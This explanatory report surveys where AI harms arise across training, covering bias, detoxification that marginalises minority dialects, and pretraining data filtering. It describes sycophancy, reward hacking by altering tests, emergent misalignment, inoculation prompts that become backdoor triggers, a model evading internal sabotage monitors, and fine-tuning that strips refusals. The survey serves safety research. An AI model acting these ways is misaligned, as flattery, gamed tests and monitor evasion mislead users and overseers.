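*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that bias appeared very early in pretraining and stayed largely stable through midtraining and post-training, though some types shifted slightly. The researchers conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their evidence does not establish this, since ordinary post-training may leave bias in place simply because it does little to target it.

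Post-training may also be insufficient because the reward models it uses can be biased. Developers build reward models from pretrained models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that differences between those pretrained models persisted through many variations of preference training. A biased reward model can then pass its bias to the model trained on its scores.

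Post-training can also hide bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that aligned models looked unbiased when asked directly but used stereotypes in word-association tasks. Alignment had made this hidden bias worse. When the context was ambiguous, the aligned models did not represent race in their early layers, which probably kept their safety training from taking effect. Steering the models to be more aware of race reduced the bias. Developers should therefore test for bias with indirect tasks as well as direct questions.

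### How did detoxification harm minorities?

Removing toxicity has harmed minority groups whether developers changed a finished model or trained a new one. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on a finished GPT-2. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model's internal activity, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The detoxified models also wrote worse continuations of tweets in African-American English, often changing the subject.

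Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered web pages. Their strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. They compared this with an output filter, which generates up to four continuations and stops when a classifier rates one as safe. The table shows how often at least one of 25 outputs was toxic:

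| Method | After a toxic prompt | After a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest pretraining filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

The output filter did better than the pretraining filter and didn't require a new model. The strictly filtered model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Filtering also worsened its predictions more for text about actresses than about actors, about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English.

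Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels used to train toxicity classifiers. Raters often misjudge African-American English as abusive, and many abusive comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect or the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. Anyone who uses the classifier to filter data, fine-tune a model or steer the model's output passes on the same mistake.

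The mistake also distorts measurements of success. The rating service Perspective scored some of the strictly filtered model's outputs as toxic, and 30.2% of those contained the word "gay". When heavily detoxified models produced outputs with high toxicity scores, human raters found most of them harmless.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on more recent web pages. A common list of banned words removed 4.2% of the text mentioning Western women and 2.3% of the text mentioning Western men, while Perspective removed 0.13% and 0.11%. A filter for writing quality removed the most, at 33.1% of the text about Western women and 44.6% of the text about Western men. The amount of text lost about each group therefore depends heavily on the filter, and developers can compare these losses before training.

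### Which harms begin in post-training?

Sycophancy, or flattery, includes agreeing with a user who is wrong. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that it must be Sydney, a sycophantic model says Sydney even though it would otherwise have said Canberra. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models almost never follow such cues. Post-training strengthened the internal direction behind this behaviour three- to fivefold. One likely cause is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Post-training may also make models give more weight to everything in the prompt.

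Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task. A model asked to write a working program might instead alter the tests so they always pass. If the grader checks only the test results, reinforcement learning makes this trick more common. A model can discover it by trial and error, so removing every description of cheating from the pretraining data wouldn't prevent it.

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. It also describes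 work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that reward hacking during reinforcement learning can cause the same kind of spread.

Emergent misalignment draws partly on what a model learned in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens internal features linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers based on these stories reliably caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the stories themselves did not.

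Tice and colleagues tested whether better pretraining data would protect a model from harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of their four models, including the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant. Even the one trained on those documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

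The benefit of the good examples did last through harmless training. After fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, the models were mostly as misaligned as they had been after post-training. So better pretraining data can improve a model's default behaviour without protecting it from later training on harmful examples.

### Do late remedies work?

A small amount of good data can reverse most of the visible damage from post-training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment.

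Dubiński and colleagues found that standard tests can miss some misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard test questions were misaligned. But when they asked for answers in the form of a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

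Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. When a model was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, the rate of misaligned answers was near zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python format. Misalignment from realistic reinforcement learning may be harder to remove. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that later safety training removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agents.

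Another remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for or permits the bad behaviour, such as telling the model that it may cheat on the tests. The model can then learn to cheat when told it may, instead of becoming dishonest in general. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. MacDiarmid's team reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

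But the training instruction can become a trigger for the unwanted behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that makes it adopt the persona of Hitler when a prompt uses a particular format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to such prompts. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs, but using the training instruction again raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in some runs.

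Inoculation left weaker triggers when the training more closely resembled reinforcement learning. In an experiment on false answers to trivia questions, restoring the instruction made 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers misaligned if it had been trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also weakened the trigger in a similar experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1.

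If the developer knows which data or grader caused the problem, the cleanest remedy is to fix that data or grader and repeat the post-training from a copy of the model saved before it was used. This can be expensive after a long reinforcement learning run, but it doesn't require new pretraining. If the cause is unknown, standard tests may miss the remaining misalignment because testers don't know which cues trigger it.

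## What do developers do, and how does releasing the weights change the choice?

Many developers filter their pretraining data for safety, but they rarely disclose enough for outsiders to judge how much harm this prevents. A company that keeps its weights private can also add safeguards around the model and improve them after release. Developers who publish their weights can't change the copies people have downloaded, so they have much more reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

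### What do developers remove?

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models with about 21 and 117 billion parameters. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful text, especially text about hazardous biology, from the pretraining data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half.

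Halving the data for gpt-oss had little visible effect. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which does about as well on general tests and whose data OpenAI had not halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two also scored similarly in biology. They concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins", but the comparison mainly tests the halving, not the filters. If a hundred documents state a fact, about fifty still state it after a random half are removed. O'Brien and colleagues got a clearer effect by removing every document their keyword list flagged.

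Other developers mostly describe removing personal, sexual or illegal material. Google filtered out "certain personal information and other sensitive data" for Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models from April 2026, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data. Beam's developers left filters for individual harms to future models and did more in post-training, where they trained one "teacher" model for general ability and another for safety, then distilled both into a single model.

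*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model from the Italian company Engineering. The company relied on its data suppliers for basic safety filtering and added its own safeguards against copyrighted text.

Developers of closed models disclose even less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering in one sentence, and its only example is personal information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) partly attributes the model's better alignment to changes in the mix of pretraining data, but doesn't describe them. Anthropic has published a detailed experiment on filtering out weapons knowledge, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether any released Claude model uses the filter. Anthropic has been more open about what it adds to training data, such as documents about Claude's constitution.

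### Do developers still keep the details secret?

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues complained that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content, but that none had given precise details. They wanted to know what each company removed, how, how much, and how it checked the result. The table applies those questions to four later or simultaneous disclosures:

| Disclosure | Material removed | Method | Amount | Measured effect |
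|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Harmful text, especially hazardous biology | Filters reused from GPT-4o | Several biology datasets cut by about half | Comparison with o4-mini |
| Gemma 4 | Personal and sensitive data | General description | None given | None given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Personal information and illegal content | List of possible techniques | None given | None given |
| Anthropic's experiment | Text about weapons of mass destruction | Six classifiers described and compared | Documents above a stated score | Tests of harmful and harmless knowledge |

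The complaint therefore still holds for most of these commercial models. OpenAI partly answered it for gpt-oss, and Anthropic mostly answered it for experimental models. The Allen Institute for AI has shown that a developer can disclose much more about a released model. It described how it filtered personal data out of Olmo 3's academic PDFs and reported the share it removed.

Everything a weapons filter caught would be useful to an attacker, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution. But a developer could safely publish the share of text removed and the model's scores with and without the filter. The comparison requires training a second model, though it could be small.

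### Is JT-Safe-V2 safe by design?

The Chinese telecoms company China Mobile presents its open-weight model JT-Safe-V2 as an example of "safety by design". Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *JT-Safe-V2* that developers should build safety into the pretraining data instead of relying on later corrections. They label documents with details such as the date, subject, source reliability and any safety concerns. The model reads these labels as context but, unlike the tags in conditional training, it doesn't learn to predict them.

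Post-training then trains the model to respond to a prefix used to request careful, safe answers. Reinforcement learning rewards accuracy, safety, consistent formatting and helpfulness.

The 35-billion-parameter JT-Safe-V2 scores well on safety tests, but so do its competitors. It beat Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B on 13 of 21 tests, lost on six and tied on two. On 12 of the tests, the two models were within a point of each other. JT-Safe-V2 led by the most on a test of faithfulness to supplied documents (92.2 against 69.6), a Chinese test of safety knowledge (97.8 against 85.8) and a test of harmful requests to agents (94.7 against 84.2).

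These results don't show how much the labels contributed. To isolate their effect, Feng and colleagues continued pretraining an already trained model, once with labels and once without. The labels raised scores on three tests, but all three measure general knowledge. Labels may help against falsehoods, because in a separate fine-tuning experiment they raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 81.5 to 86.5.

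JT-Safe-V2 shows that an open-weight model can behave safely as released, but it does not include a fine-tuning attack to test whether the model would stay safe after someone modified it. That test matters because labelling a dangerous document leaves it in the training data, so the model can still learn from it.

### What do the rules require?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using an official template. The template has a field for a general description of how the developer removes illegal content, but none for the amount removed or the effect on the model. It also doesn't specifically cover information that is dangerous but legal, such as a published paper on making a virus more contagious.

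Developers' public descriptions of what they do can be very general. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists measures that "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemma 4, states that filtering "may involve" removing pornographic or violent content and child sexual abuse material.

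AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment by a research group in Dublin, gave Google's summary a C for both transparency and usefulness. The summary lost marks mainly for general answers where the template calls for details. For example, Google named only broad sectors such as education and government when asked to list large public datasets. But the part on data processing, which includes filtering, scored 90% for transparency. A developer can evidently score well on this part without revealing what its filters achieved.

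The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, addresses safety researchers' concerns more directly. Its chapter on the most capable models lists filtering training data as an example of a suitable safeguard. Under this chapter, safeguards should also be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. However, developers choose the safeguards, and the code doesn't specify how much fine-tuning they should withstand.

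### What can a developer do if it keeps the weights?

A company can monitor and restrict how people use a closed model, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity abilities as "Critical", meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to the system card, OpenAI uses classifiers to help block harmful requests and monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have it use tools. OpenAI can also make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users who seem to pose a high risk.

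OpenAI can change these safeguards after release because everyone uses the model through OpenAI's computers. But it has to keep paying for the safeguards, and it describes the computing cost of the monitoring as significant. That cost grows with use, whereas retraining is a large single expense.

Such safeguards can also fail. In tests where OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to carry out sabotage, the model sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that input classifiers are unlikely to stop every attack, so filtering pretraining data can be worthwhile for closed models too. If someone stole the weights, they could run the model without OpenAI's classifiers and monitors, but filtering would still offer some protection.

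OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add safeguards to copies of gpt-oss already released or revoke access to them. A business that builds a product on gpt-oss can add its own classifiers, but an attacker has no reason to.

### How did OpenAI decide to publish gpt-oss?

OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could do with gpt-oss by attacking it first. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of GPU time but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

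The team first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. On one test that includes planning biological attacks, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above human experts.

The researchers also tried to make gpt-oss better at biology by training it to search the web and to answer questions from WMDP and other collections. It also had to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory instructions. Even so, gpt-oss remained worse than experts at correcting such instructions. It scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold.

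The team also considered how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the maliciously trained version scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The team had not given R1 the same malicious training, so they probably overestimated the difference. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little biological risk.

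This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but when many developers use it, danger can build up, because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available and then becomes the standard for the next. The decision also depended on the model's limited abilities, since its refusals had failed, so the same argument could not justify publishing GPT-6 Astra.

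### What if a developer discovers a new harm?

Suppose testers find that a model gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus. The best use of money depends on whether the weights are public and on when the discovery comes:

| | A month before release | A month after release |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Add a classifier and refusal training, then test both | Do the same for all users, and restrict access until it works |
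| Open-weight model | Test the model with malicious fine-tuning; if the risk is serious, delay release and retrain on filtered data | Publish a safer version and warn users, but put most of the money into the next model |

The closed developer can usually avoid retraining in either month. It should still filter the subject out of the next model's training data, especially if its current safeguards keep failing. If a simple fix doesn't work after release, it can withdraw the model or limit the subject to approved users, though it can't take back advice the model has already given.

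An open-weight developer has a harder choice before release, because attackers can undo refusal training and unlearning for little money, and retraining may take too long. Pretraining the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. On 2,048 H100s it would take about 43 days, so a month would not be enough to retrain, even without counting post-training and testing. The developer could offer the model as a closed service in the meantime.

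Delaying a release is a realistic option. OpenAI postponed its open-weight models in July 2025 because of security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, and published them the following month.

Filtering in advance takes much less computation than retraining. At the rate O'Brien and colleagues reported, filtering 10 trillion tokens would take about 52,000 GPU-hours, or 2.5% of the GPU-hours needed to pretrain the larger gpt-oss model. If computation is the only consideration, filtering out a subject is worthwhile when the chance of otherwise having to retrain because of it is more than about one in forty. However, the developer has to anticipate the right subject, and building the filter takes additional work.

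Retraining an open-weight model after release just to remove knowledge of viruses makes little sense, because attackers would keep using the old copy. Filtering the training data for the next model is more useful, provided that model will be more capable than the ones attackers already have. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend measures outside the model, such as monitoring how people use and modify open-weight models.

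A corrected version is much more useful when the people using the model want the correction. If an open-weight model insults customers or gives bad medical advice, most businesses will switch to a better one. The developer should therefore fine-tune the model whether it finds the fault before or after release, and check that the correction survives ordinary fine-tuning.

If a model has memorised someone's phone number, a closed developer can block it with an output filter. An open-weight developer can release a corrected version for honest users, but anyone who wants the number can still extract it from the old version. Open-weight developers should therefore test for memorised personal data before publishing the weights, and delay the release if the leaks are serious.
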